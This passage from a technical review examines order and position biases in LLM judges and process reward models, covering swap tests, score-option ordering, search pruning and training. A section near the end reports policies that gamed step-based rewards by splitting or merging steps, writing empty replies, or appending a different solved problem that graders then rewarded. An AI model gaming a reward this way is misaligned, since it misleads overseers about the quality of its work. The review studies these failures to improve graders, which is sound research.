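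To get better ratings, the researchers put about 13 traces into one input, so the model reads the marks on earlier traces before it rates the next. When every trace had the same label, the combined rating could become much too high, "regardless of the actual error positions". This happened when the marks put the error at the first step of every trace, and when they showed no error in any trace. Repeating a label evidently made the model more likely to predict it again.

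This effect is the opposite of the contrast among the AI judges of research proposals, possibly because the earlier verdicts followed a different pattern. The uPRM labels formed an unbroken series, while the proposal judges saw a mix of acceptances and rejections.

The researchers added a penalty that applies when these two kinds of label make up more than 75% of a batch, with longer traces counting slightly more. In a batch of 13 traces of equal length, the penalty starts when ten have these labels. It prevents the labels from all becoming the same but does not prevent milder copying. Researchers could measure that copying with the same rating method by keeping all 13 traces fixed, changing the labels on the first 12 and recording the label probabilities for the last. The paper reports no such measurement, so the size of the effect is unknown.

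Seeing earlier verdicts may also help, because the model can infer from them what standard to apply. On ProcessBench, uPRM scored 58.3 on GSM8K and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for its base model rating one trace at a time. The paper attributes the improvement to the joint ratings. However, uPRM had also been trained on PRM800K solutions, unlike the base model. Testing a version trained on ratings of single traces would separate the two causes.

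The trained uPRM processes one trace at a time, with the same neutral token after every step, so its input never includes its own verdicts. Order effects may still have distorted the ratings it learned from.

### Judging along the way or at the end

Under the belief-adjustment model, people who revise their opinion after each item should show different order effects from people who judge only at the end. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, ICLR 2026) examined whether the timing of judgment similarly affects language models. Many models diverged from human behaviour, and newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors.

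This is a reason to distrust predictions about AI graders based on the belief-adjustment model. It also means we can't assume that newer graders have less position bias than the 2023 models Stureborg and colleagues tested. But Cekinmez and colleagues considered settings where the order of evidence should be irrelevant, and the order of steps in a derivation usually matters.

The timing of judgment combines whether a grader has seen the later steps with whether it can see its own earlier verdicts, but researchers could vary the two separately.

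| | Earlier verdicts in the input | No earlier verdicts in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps hidden | Running verdicts, as in GenPRM | A single-pass PRM such as uPRM, or a separate call on a trace cut after the judged step |
| Later steps visible | A list of verdicts after the full trace | A separate call for each step, with the full trace |

Waiting until a solution is complete before grading it doesn't prevent one verdict from affecting the next. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains graders that receive a complete solution and then write a verdict for each step, with or without a critique before it, so the grader has already written four verdicts when it judges step 5.

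### One call or many

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in the bottom row of the table. They had GPT-5.4 mini grade 200 solutions from *Hard2Verify*, 1,860 steps in all. In one design, a single call returned a list of verdicts for the whole solution. In the other, each step had its own call, which included the full solution.

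Separate calls caught fewer of the incorrect steps than one call that returned a list, but a larger share of the steps they rejected were incorrect. The researchers also ran the separate calls several times and counted a step as rejected if any run rejected it. They needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to catch as many incorrect steps as the single call.

Justified inheritance could explain much of this difference. Under the list prompt, the grader must reject any step based on an earlier error. Once it has rejected step 3, it can reject a later step that uses the same result without finding the mistake again, as it would have to in a separate call. Assimilation could also contribute, if the grader rejects sound steps because it rejected earlier ones. But separate calls also let the model concentrate on one step at a time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing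 earlier verdicts.

The step labels could help distinguish these explanations. If separate calls mainly miss steps that inherit an error, the list probably benefits from inheritance. If the list's false alarms tend to come right after another rejection, and separate calls accept the same steps, assimilation is more likely.

Barkallah and colleagues also tried grading each step in a separate call that included only the problem and that step. The grader caught fewer incorrect steps and raised more false alarms than it did with the full solution. Without the earlier steps, a grader can't tell when a step relies on an earlier mistake, so hiding earlier verdicts is useful only if the steps themselves stay visible.

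The best design depends partly on when a developer needs the scores. When a search uses scores to choose the next step, later steps don't exist yet, so only the designs in the top row are possible. For finished solutions, grading each step in a separate call prevents one verdict from affecting another, but a ten-step solution needs ten calls, and the grader may miss more inherited errors.

Barkallah and colleagues' full method combines separate and joint judgment. It rewrites a proof as self-contained modules and checks each in its own call, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. A final call uses all the error reports to regrade each step of the original proof. When that call only matched the reports to steps without regrading them, the method did worse than a single call on the original proof. Here the benefit of reviewing all the reports together seems to have outweighed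 any anchoring on them.

No study seems to have directly compared running verdicts with a final list using the same grader and traces. The test of whole-log and step-by-step judging on agent logs is not such a comparison, because the step-by-step judge also stopped at the first mistake it reported. Zhao and colleagues' main ablations don't show how much GenPRM relies on its earlier critiques, because they remove the critiques or the programs from every step at once. Removing only the critiques of earlier steps would be a closer test, but GenPRM was trained with those critiques present, so its scores might get worse simply because the input was unfamiliar. A fair comparison would need a second version trained without those earlier critiques.

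## The order of candidate answers, rubric criteria and score options

Besides the trace, a grading prompt may contain a rival solution, a reference answer, a list of criteria or a scale of possible scores. Researchers can reorder these additions without breaking an argument, so the designs that fail on derivations, from a simple swap to a Latin square, work here. Most of the evidence concerns whole answers. It applies most directly to steps when a grader chooses between two candidate next steps, as in MPBench's search task, or picks a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect" from a list.

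### Position consistency and preference fairness

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 language models acting as judges. The judges chose the better of two answers to general questions (the MT-Bench benchmark) or software tasks (DevBench), and saw each pair in both orders. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the outcome stays the same after the swap. Preference fairness measures the direction of the remaining verdicts. The published formula reduces to

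preference fairness = r − p,

where r is the share of pairs in which the judge favours the second place and p the share in which it favours the first. A judge that always picks the first answer scores −1, and one that always picks the second scores +1.

| Judge | MT-Bench: consistency | MT-Bench: fairness | DevBench: consistency | DevBench: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
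| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

The bias depends on the judge and the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has almost no preference on MT-Bench but clearly prefers the second answer on DevBench, while Gemini 1.5 Pro shows the reverse. Prompt length made little difference.

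Shi and colleagues also gave four judges lists of three answers. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 with pairs to 0.68 with lists of three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some drop is expected, because the same answer has to win in three orders instead of two. A judge that chose at random would have a consistency of 0.50 with pairs and about 0.11 with lists of three.

### Unstable verdicts and biased ones

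A verdict that changes after a swap might also have changed if the order had stayed the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 closely matched pairs. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. A judge with that rate of variation and no position bias would still give different verdicts on up to 24% of pairs after a swap (2 × 0.864 × 0.136). Some of the 13.6% may come from order, since Yagubyan describes the order as randomised between runs.

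Shi and colleagues repeated identical prompts to check how much verdicts varied by chance. GPT-4o gave the same verdict almost every time on MT-Bench, so nearly all of its inconsistency after a swap came from the change of order.

Newer models also combine high repeatability with position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, including frontier models from April 2026, on about 541,000 judgments. Two judges in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10, which Norman and colleagues call severe. A judge can have both, because one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Running the same prompt several times therefore doesn't reveal order effects. Bias toward longer answers was below 0.011 in every judge.

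### How the answers affect the bias

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one answer was much better than the other, but part of this relationship follows from how they measured the quality gap. They used the distance between an answer's win rate and 50%, and counted an inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. A judge that is consistent on 40% of pairs therefore can't produce a gap above 20 points, however much the answers differ in quality.

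A better test would measure quality independently of the judge. The pairs in *FormalRewardBench*, described earlier, come close to this because one proof is correct and the other is not, yet swapping their order still had a very large effect on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. A large difference in quality evidently reduces the order effect only if the judge can recognise the difference.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the quality of the options. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between job candidates and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four quality levels and compared options within each level. All three models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, though they switched at different levels. With three options, some models preferred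 the middle one. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle option for one set of colours when its output was nearly deterministic.

If graders of solutions behave the same way, they would favour the first of two sound solutions and the second of two flawed ones. On a benchmark with both kinds of pair, these biases could cancel out, giving a preference fairness near zero even though both are present.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether order only breaks ties, and found that it can override a real but weak preference. With nearly deterministic output, the models chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time in all 12 combinations of model and colour quality, as they might if they were indifferent between the colours. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes output more random, eight of the 12 combinations showed a significant preference for one colour. The researchers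 had deliberately picked pairs of colours without a consistent winner, so the effect of order should be smaller for ordinary pairs.

### Reward models that see one answer at a time

A scalar reward model reads a question and one response and outputs a single score, much as a PRM does for a step. It never sees other responses, but the question itself may list answer options. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option through positions A to D. A model was counted as correct if it gave the highest reward to the response with the correct option.

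The accuracy of all five models depended on the position of the correct option. DeBERTa, an older model, was biased towards the last option, while the four newer models were more biased towards the first option than the last. The effect was larger in grade-school mathematics, where the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, it ranged from 0.8 to 15.0 points.

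Even Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate of the five models on a general benchmark for reward models, was sensitive to the order of the options. When the researchers wrote the options as a sentence instead of a lettered list, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions, but on another dataset the difference was zero.

Fein and colleagues did not test PRMs, but a PRM also takes the question as input, so it could show the same bias on multiple-choice problems, especially at the step that states the chosen option.

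### Score options and criteria

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, six open-weight judges rated texts on a five-point scale, with the scores listed in ten different orders. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first position 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose all five at close to equal rates.

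Two-option scales are the most relevant to step verdicts, and for most of the judges they produced more bias than three- or five-option scales. The published bias measure for Gemma-3-27B corresponds to a split of about 59% to 41% between the two positions, compared with about 52% to 48% for GPT-OSS-20B. The options described good and bad writing, so the split might differ for "correct" and "incorrect".

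When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also changed its average score. The gap between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 in one case. Anchoring on earlier verdicts may contribute, because moving a criterion changes which scores the judge has written before it scores that criterion. A prompted grader that rates each step for both validity and usefulness could show the same effect.

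These shifts are large enough to change which answer ranks first. The researchers ranked four answers to each question twice, once using scores given with the score options in the usual order and once using the average score over ten orders. The top answer differed for 15% to 41% of questions. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed for 21% to 38%. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because repeated scoring with one order mostly gives whole numbers, while averaging over ten orders gives finer scores.

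### A swap test on process scores

The swap test closest to step scoring is in *MM-OPERA*, a benchmark that asks models how two unlike things are connected. For example, an armadillo and Kevlar fabric both offer protection. A judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer and scores it in one of two ways.

The ordinary score runs from 0 to 4. For the process score, the judge first rewrites the answer as a chain of steps and rates each step's quality, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The total is

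0.9 s₁ + 0.81 s₂ + 0.729 s₃ + …

A perfect two-step chain scores 1.71, and no chain can reach 9. The nine models tested averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 on one task and between 0.2 and 0.6 on the other.

The researchers shuffled the order of the reference and the model's answer for 500 samples from each task. Scores differed by an average of 0.087 under ordinary scoring and 0.156 under process scoring. The two methods use different scales, with typical scores of about 2.2 and 0.9 averaged over both tasks, so the differences are roughly 4% and 18% of a typical score.

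Neither position has a systematic advantage, so much of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing it with the variation between runs of an identical prompt would show how much. The process score also varies with the number of steps the judge divides the answer into. For example, a third step with a quality of 0.8 adds 0.58 to the total. The swap could therefore change the score by changing how the judge divides the answer, even if it rates the reasoning the same.

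### Graders that reason first

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) found that position bias in multiple-choice answers grows with the length of a model's reasoning, although writing out the reasoning before the verdict might be expected to reduce it. The paper tested 13 configurations, including small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and ordinary models prompted to reason. TokenFeed's summary of the paper, *The longer AI thinks the more it cheats*, reports a significant correlation between length and bias in 12 of the 13, ranging from 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy.

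According to NeuronFeed's *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias*, the full DeepSeek-R1 model had little position bias overall, with an average score of 0.019, but its score was 0.071 for the longest quarter of its reasoning.

Difficulty could explain part of this, since a hard question can lead to both longer reasoning and more guessing. To test this, the researchers restarted models from different points in their own reasoning. R1-Qwen-7B switched to an option in its preferred position 16% of the time when restarted early and 32% when restarted late. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but only long reasoning has late restart points, so hard questions may be overrepresented among the late restarts.

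Other results are mixed:

- In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models were less affected than other models by where the relevant document appeared among several. That test concerns the place of information in the prompt, not the place of the chosen option.
- In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking four small models to explain their choices raised the estimated bias in three of them, in one case from 0.17 to 2.63. In the fourth it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The models' choices also generally became more deterministic, which may account for some of the change.
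- In the research on score options, GPT-OSS-20B's bias on stories fell sharply when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, then rose slightly at high effort.

Written reasoning can evidently reduce, increase or reverse a grader's position bias. A developer whose grader writes out its reasoning before scoring would need to run the swap test with reasoning on and compare short critiques with long ones.

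An effect of critique length could also look like an effect of step depth. Suppose a grader's preference for the first-listed verdict grows with the length of its critique, and late steps get longer critiques. The grader will then become stricter along the trace if the prompt lists "incorrect" first, and more lenient if it lists "correct" first. Reversing the two options would reveal the cause, but no published study seems to have tried this on steps.

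### What averaging over orders can and can't remove

The usual remedy is to judge both orders and average the scores. Suppose that answers x and y deserve scores of q(x) and q(y), and that whichever comes first gains a bonus b. The lead of x over y is then

- q(x) − q(y) + b when x comes first
- q(x) − q(y) − b when y comes first.

The average is q(x) − q(y), so the bonus cancels out. If its size depends on the answer, however, the average becomes

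q(x) − q(y) + [b(x) − b(y)] / 2.

For example, x might open with a confident summary that impresses the judge only when x comes first. In the table, x deserves a score of 7.0 and y deserves 7.2, and only x gains from coming first.

| Order | Score for x | Score for y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| x first | 7.6 | 7.2 | x |
| y first | 7.0 | 7.2 | y |
| Average | 7.3 | 7.2 | x |

The worse answer still wins when the judge's results are averaged over both orders. More runs of the same two orders would not help, because the average is already free of noise.

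A more cautious rule is to declare a tie when the two orders give different winners. This avoids the mistake in the table, but it discards information whenever a constant bonus is larger than the real difference between the answers. GPT-4o's consistency on MT-Bench is 0.76, so about a quarter of the pairs would be declared ties for this reason alone. Yin and colleagues recommend repeating both orders at a higher temperature, so that a weak preference can show up in how often each answer wins.

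### The cost of more orders

Judging a pair in both orders takes two calls instead of one. Comparing every pair among eight solutions in both orders takes 56 calls, whereas scoring each solution separately takes eight.

Longer lists need more than one swap. Shi and colleagues used cyclic orders, like the first Latin square above, which balance position but not the effect of one answer on the next. A list of eight answers then needs eight calls, each with all eight answers in the prompt. The research on score options also used the same orders in reverse, which balances the two directions but doubles the number of calls.

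Random orders are simpler and can stop at any number. If the score varies between orders with a standard deviation of σ, the average of k independent random orders has a standard error of

σ / √k.

With σ = 0.4 points, the error is 0.4 for one order, 0.2 for four and 0.1 for sixteen. The variance is proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of orders, so three orders should give 74% of the variance reduction that ten give, and five should give 89%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found gains close to these. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Balanced orders did little better than random ones, and reading the same order ten times recovered only 8% of the gain.

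The average over random orders approaches the judge's mean score over all possible orders, but that mean can still be wrong for the reason shown in the table. Using ten balanced orders instead of ten readings of the usual order clearly improved agreement with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Most of the clearest gains were for judges that had a strong bias at the start.

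## Effects on answer selection, search and training

A position bias does different damage depending on how developers use the scores. To follow it through each use, write the score of step t as

r_t = q_t + b(t),

where q_t is the score the step deserves and b(t) is an offset that depends only on position. The examples below mostly use b(t) = −0.05(t − 1), which describes a grader that becomes slightly stricter with every step. The first step gets the score it deserves, and the eighth loses 0.35. The formula treats sound and faulty steps alike. GPT-5-mini's growing strictness on PRM800K was roughly of this kind, since it rejected more steps of both sorts as the trace went on.

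### Choosing among finished solutions

For best-of-N selection, developers combine the step scores of each solution into one number. If they add the scores of a trace with T steps, the total offset is

b(1) + … + b(T) = −0.025 T(T − 1).

This depends only on length, as does the mean's offset of −0.025(T − 1). Both cancel when two traces have the same number of steps, but not when the lengths differ.

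Suppose a sound eight-step trace should score 0.9 at every step. Another trace has three steps, which should score 0.9, 0.65 and 0.9 because the second is flawed.

| Rule | Sound trace: deserved | Sound trace: observed | Flawed trace: deserved | Flawed trace: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
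| Product | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Sum | 7.20 | 5.80 | 2.45 | 2.30 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the minimum, the last step of the sound trace falls to 0.55 and the flawed step only to 0.60, so the flawed solution wins. It also wins under the mean and the last-step rule. It wins under the product even without an offset, because eight factors of 0.9 multiply to only 0.43. The sound trace wins under the sum, but only because it is longer, and a bad long solution would beat a good short one for the same reason.

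When a trace's score is the minimum of its step scores, the offset can make a worse solution outrank a better one even if both have the same number of steps. For example, two eight-step traces might deserve 0.9 on every step but one. The first has a flawed second step that deserves 0.65, and the second has a slightly unclear last step that deserves 0.85. The offset is largest at the last step, where it lowers both traces' scores by 0.35. The observed minimum is therefore 0.55 for the first trace and 0.50 for the second, both at the last step, so the flawed solution ranks higher.

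These results assume that the offset depends on the step number. If it depends instead on the step's relative position in the trace, its average is about the same for traces of any length, so it nearly cancels when traces are compared by their mean step score. Comparisons by minimum score could still be affected. The published figures for GPT-5-mini use relative position, so they don't show which assumption is correct.

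Random error can also make the lowest step score fall as solutions get longer. If step scores are independent and normally distributed around 0.9, the lowest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations below 0.9, while the lowest of three is only 0.85 standard deviations below. A preference for short solutions therefore doesn't prove a position bias.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared all six rules on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The comparison used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, to write eight solutions to each problem and one PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to choose among them.

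| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last step | 72.7% |
| Minimum | 72.2% |
| Mean | 72.1% |
| Product | 72.0% |
| Maximum | 68.8% |
| Sum | 67.6% |

The first four rules don't differ significantly. The sum favors long solutions, which would explain why it ranks last, and the maximum does badly because one good step is enough for a high score, however many bad steps there are. A strong offset should have separated the mean from the minimum more clearly, unless most candidates had similar lengths. So there is no sign that position bias spoils many of this PRM's selections, and the reversals in the first table remain a prediction.

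### Longer steps, higher scores

There is firmer evidence for the effect of step length on selection. *CoLD* lengthened the steps of existing solutions, either by repeating each step or by having a language model reword it at greater length with the same content. PRMs gave the longer versions higher scores.

One experiment tested how length bias affects selection. Each PRM ranked 16 solutions per problem, eight originals and eight lengthened versions, by their lowest step score. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct had written the originals, a PRM trained on PRM800K picked solutions that averaged 440 tokens. A version trained to ignore length picked solutions that averaged 258 tokens, and accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%. With two other generators, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

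The preference for length therefore leads the PRM to choose wordier solutions and fewer correct ones. But half of the candidates were deliberately padded, so the PRM had far more chances to choose a needlessly long solution than it would in an ordinary sample. The experiment also tested only the choice between existing texts, so it doesn't show that a model trained on these scores would learn to write longer steps, although the arithmetic suggests that it would.

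### What cancels in a guided search

In a guided search, the PRM scores solutions before they are complete. The most common method is beam search. At each depth, a generator proposes several next steps for each partial solution, the PRM scores the results, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring few.

All the candidates at a given depth have the same number of steps, so b(t) adds the same amount to each and doesn't change the ranking, even if the PRM is equally lenient toward every early step. The same is true when the search ranks candidates by the running sum of their scores, as in Chen, Wang and colleagues' *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*.

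The offset matters again when candidates differ in depth, as when a beam holds both finished and unfinished solutions. Best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score, whatever its length. If a PRM scored deeper steps more strictly, the search would keep returning to solutions it had barely started. In Cinquin and colleagues' comparison, best-first search had an accuracy of 46.0%, against about 72% for beam search, but it stopped at the first finished solution it reached, which may account for much of the gap.

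A fixed cut-off also makes the offset matter again. With a cut-off of 0.6, the strict grader in the examples would discard every sound line of reasoning at step 8, because it gives 0.55 to a step that deserves 0.9. A grader with the opposite bias would let flawed branches through, and the search would waste computation on them.

### Early mistakes that a search can't undo

Beam search works less well when early scores fail to separate good beginnings from bad ones. Suppose a search keeps one branch, and the PRM gives a sound first step 0.80 and a flawed one 0.85. The search drops the sound branch. At step 5 the PRM may correctly score the remaining branch at 0.1, but the search can no longer return to the sound one. In best-of-N selection, the same PRM would have scored both solutions in full.

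Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, worked out how likely such losses are. Their model adds random noise to the deserved score and the bias. Call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer. If m candidates are viable and n are not, a search that keeps only the top candidate picks a dead end with a probability of at least

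Φ(a)^m × [1 − Φ(a + g)^n]

for any value of a. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and g is the viable candidates' greatest lead, with bias included, in standard deviations of the noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets a lucky score above a cut-off. The second is the chance that at least one dead end gets a score lucky enough to pass it.

Suppose a search keeps only the top-scoring candidate at each step, choosing from two viable candidates and six dead ends. If the viable candidates lead by one standard deviation in score, the search keeps a dead end at least 17% of the time. Doubling the lead cuts this to about 3.5%, but the search has to succeed at every step, so over ten steps the risk grows to 30%. Adding candidates can raise the risk, because each extra dead end might score highest by luck. Keeping w candidates instead of one lowers it, because the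 search then fails only if w dead ends outscore every viable candidate.

In this model, losing the last viable branch is as final at step 9 as at step 1. Early steps are more dangerous only because Joo and Klabjan assume that errors are largest there. *PRM-BAS* (2025), which covers problems with images, gives some support for that assumption. Its PRM's training loss was highest, and its scores varied most, on early steps. However, high loss can simply mean that the outcome is still open, and no grader could remove that uncertainty.

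### Measured pruning errors

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined where failed beam searches went wrong. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of four completions reached the correct answer for GSM8K, or one of 16 for the harder MATH problems. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the search had valid candidates at some step but kept none of them. In the rest, the generator had produced no valid candidate to keep.

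Those searches used a value model, not a PRM trained on step labels. Yu and colleagues tested both kinds of grader on the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidate first steps. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the graders became little better at keeping one, and sometimes became worse. This is the most direct evidence that PRMs prune good solutions at the start.

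The losses build up in large searches. The table compares PRM-guided search with independent sampling on MATH. It gives the difference, in percentage points, in the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct.

| Difficulty | One solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |

A single guided solution is better than a single unguided one, but 32 guided solutions find far fewer correct answers than 32 independent ones. Some of this may be due to the Math-Shepherd training labels, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy. They don't break down the failed selections by depth, so their results can't show whether early selections are more likely to fail than late ones.

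Cinquin and colleagues directly measured how the correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer changes with depth. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. They interpret the gap as a weakness in the PRM's early judgments. But even a perfect grader's scores would correlate somewhat less at earlier steps, because a solution that is sound at step 2 can still go wrong at step 9. The two figures also come from somewhat different sets of problems, since only long solutions have a step ten places from the end.

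Their searches also gained nothing from the extra guidance. Beam search reached 71.9% at best, no better than best-of-N, even though it generated many more tokens. In a search that kept only one branch, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 left accuracy at about 71%. The finished solutions had fewer steps than those from best-of-N.

An intervention provides better evidence than these correlations. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied particle filtering, which keeps a population of partial solutions and repeatedly resamples it, drawing a solution with score r with probability proportional to e^r. They found that a PRM gave partial solutions higher scores than their chances of success justified, and that the population soon filled with copies of a few high-scoring solutions.

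The cause must be the differences between early scores, which were larger than the evidence warranted. The high average can't be the cause, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the chances of being drawn unchanged. Giannone and colleagues evened out the weights during the first half of the steps whenever the population became too uniform, without changing the PRM. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 26.6% to 38.9% for a small Qwen3 model.

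The gain supports the view that early pruning loses correct answers. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and accuracy fell from 20.0% to 18.9% with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Ordinary particle filtering also tended to settle on shorter answers, so part of the benefit at 12,000 tokens may come from giving long solutions time to finish. Evening out the weights in the second half instead would show whether the gain depends on doing it early.

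### What an offset would reward in training

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) writes solutions, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write solutions like those with the highest rewards. The policy can change how it divides its work into steps, which a selection rule can't do.

When step scores are summed, the usual offset lowers the total by 0.5 for a five-step trace and by 2.25 for a ten-step trace. A policy that writes the same ten operations two to a step therefore reduces the penalty by 1.75 without reasoning any better. Whether merging steps this way raises the total reward depends on what each step would score without the offset. If every step would score 0.9, the ten-step version still gets the higher total, 6.75 against 4.0, and each added step raises the total until the nineteenth, which would add nothing. Merging does raise the total if developers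 first subtract a typical score from each step, so that an ordinary sound step scores about zero. If scores are averaged instead of summed, merging raises the result by 0.125 whatever the typical score is.

If the offset has the opposite sign, b(t) = +0.05(t − 1), it adds a total of 2.25 over ten steps and 0.5 over five. A policy can therefore increase its reward by padding, for example by splitting one calculation into several or restating what it has already shown. When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, padding works best at the start. A flawed second step that should score 0.65 scores 0.70. Adding four harmless lines at the beginning makes it the sixth step and raises its score to 0.90, the same as a sound first step.

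An offset can also assign blame to the wrong step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training rule based on the minimum, in which every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score and later steps receive zero. Suppose the only flaw in an eight-step trace is at step 2, which deserves a score of 0.65. Without an offset, the rule identifies step 2 as the worst. With the negative offset, step 8 has the lowest score, 0.55, so all eight steps receive that score.

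### Policies that exploited step count

Several training runs have ended with the policy manipulating its steps. The policy in each run was a Qwen2.5 model with about seven billion parameters.

| Source | Reward | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| *ScalePRM* | 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps judged correct | More and smaller steps |
| *ScalePRM* | Final verdict plus step scores divided by the number of steps | One step |
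| Cheng and colleagues | Sum of step scores | Plans with no solution |
| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum rule, minus an average step score for every step | One very long step |
| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum rule | Irrelevant or empty replies |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | Scores from uPRM, the PRM trained without labels | One step |

In the first run, a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several lines. The reward formula explains this without position bias. If one of five steps is wrong, 80% are correct. Splitting the four correct steps into nine raises that share to 90% and the reward by 0.04, although the mistake remains.

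The collapse to one step in *ScalePRM* also has an arithmetic cause. Each correct step in a K-step solution receives a reward of 1/K, so the total for a fully correct solution is 1, regardless of its length. The method then subtracts the average step reward, μ, from every step, which reduces the total to 1 − Kμ. If μ is 0.1, the total is 0.9 for a one-step solution and 0.2 for an eight-step solution. Cheng and colleagues trace their own one-step collapse to a similar subtraction, and the collapse disappeared when they made the baseline independent of the number of steps.

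Summing the rewards did the most damage, with training collapsing at update 25. By update 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Under the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the best version reached 49.3%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to planning steps earning higher scores than attempts at a solution, a difference that summing magnified. Planning usually comes first, so a PRM that scored early steps too high could have had the same effect, but they didn't test for this.

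These runs show that policies exploit step count when the reward makes this possible, but none of them measured b(t), so they don't show that a position bias was responsible. Training two otherwise identical policies on one PRM's scores, with a known offset added for only one policy, would isolate the offset's effect. The nearest thing to a real offset is in another *ScalePRM* run, where the policy wrote longer and longer solutions and the PRM found few errors in them. The PRM may have scored late steps too leniently, or the added steps may have been too trivial to contain errors.

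Other failures depend more clearly on what comes before or after a passage. Under the minimum rule, the policy eventually wrote replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all, and the PRM rewarded them. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask, which makes the PRM score an opening line without access to the text after it. A line that would be harmless at the start of a real answer can therefore be rewarded even when no solution follows.

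The other failure occurred in *ScalePRM* when the reward was only the grader's final verdict, with no rules about format. After attempting the assigned problem, the policy added a different problem and solved it. The graders judged the addition instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. This resembles a recency effect, but the researchers didn't try putting the solved problem first, so the graders may have been responding to a correct solution anywhere in the text.

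## Corrections and how well they work

Judging two answers in both orders and averaging the scores removes part of an order effect, but the steps of most derivations make no sense when shuffled. Corrections for step scores therefore change what the grader reads, tell it about its past mistakes, or adjust its scores afterwards. Published tests of these corrections mostly measure overall accuracy, which can improve even if scores still depend on position as much as before.

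### Reading the steps in reverse

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* describes BiPRM, which scores every step twice. The forward stream works like an ordinary PRM. The reverse stream uses the same model but lists the steps from last to first, so it scores step t after reading the steps that come later:

forward score: r_t(F) = f(s_t | q, s_1, …, s_{t−1})

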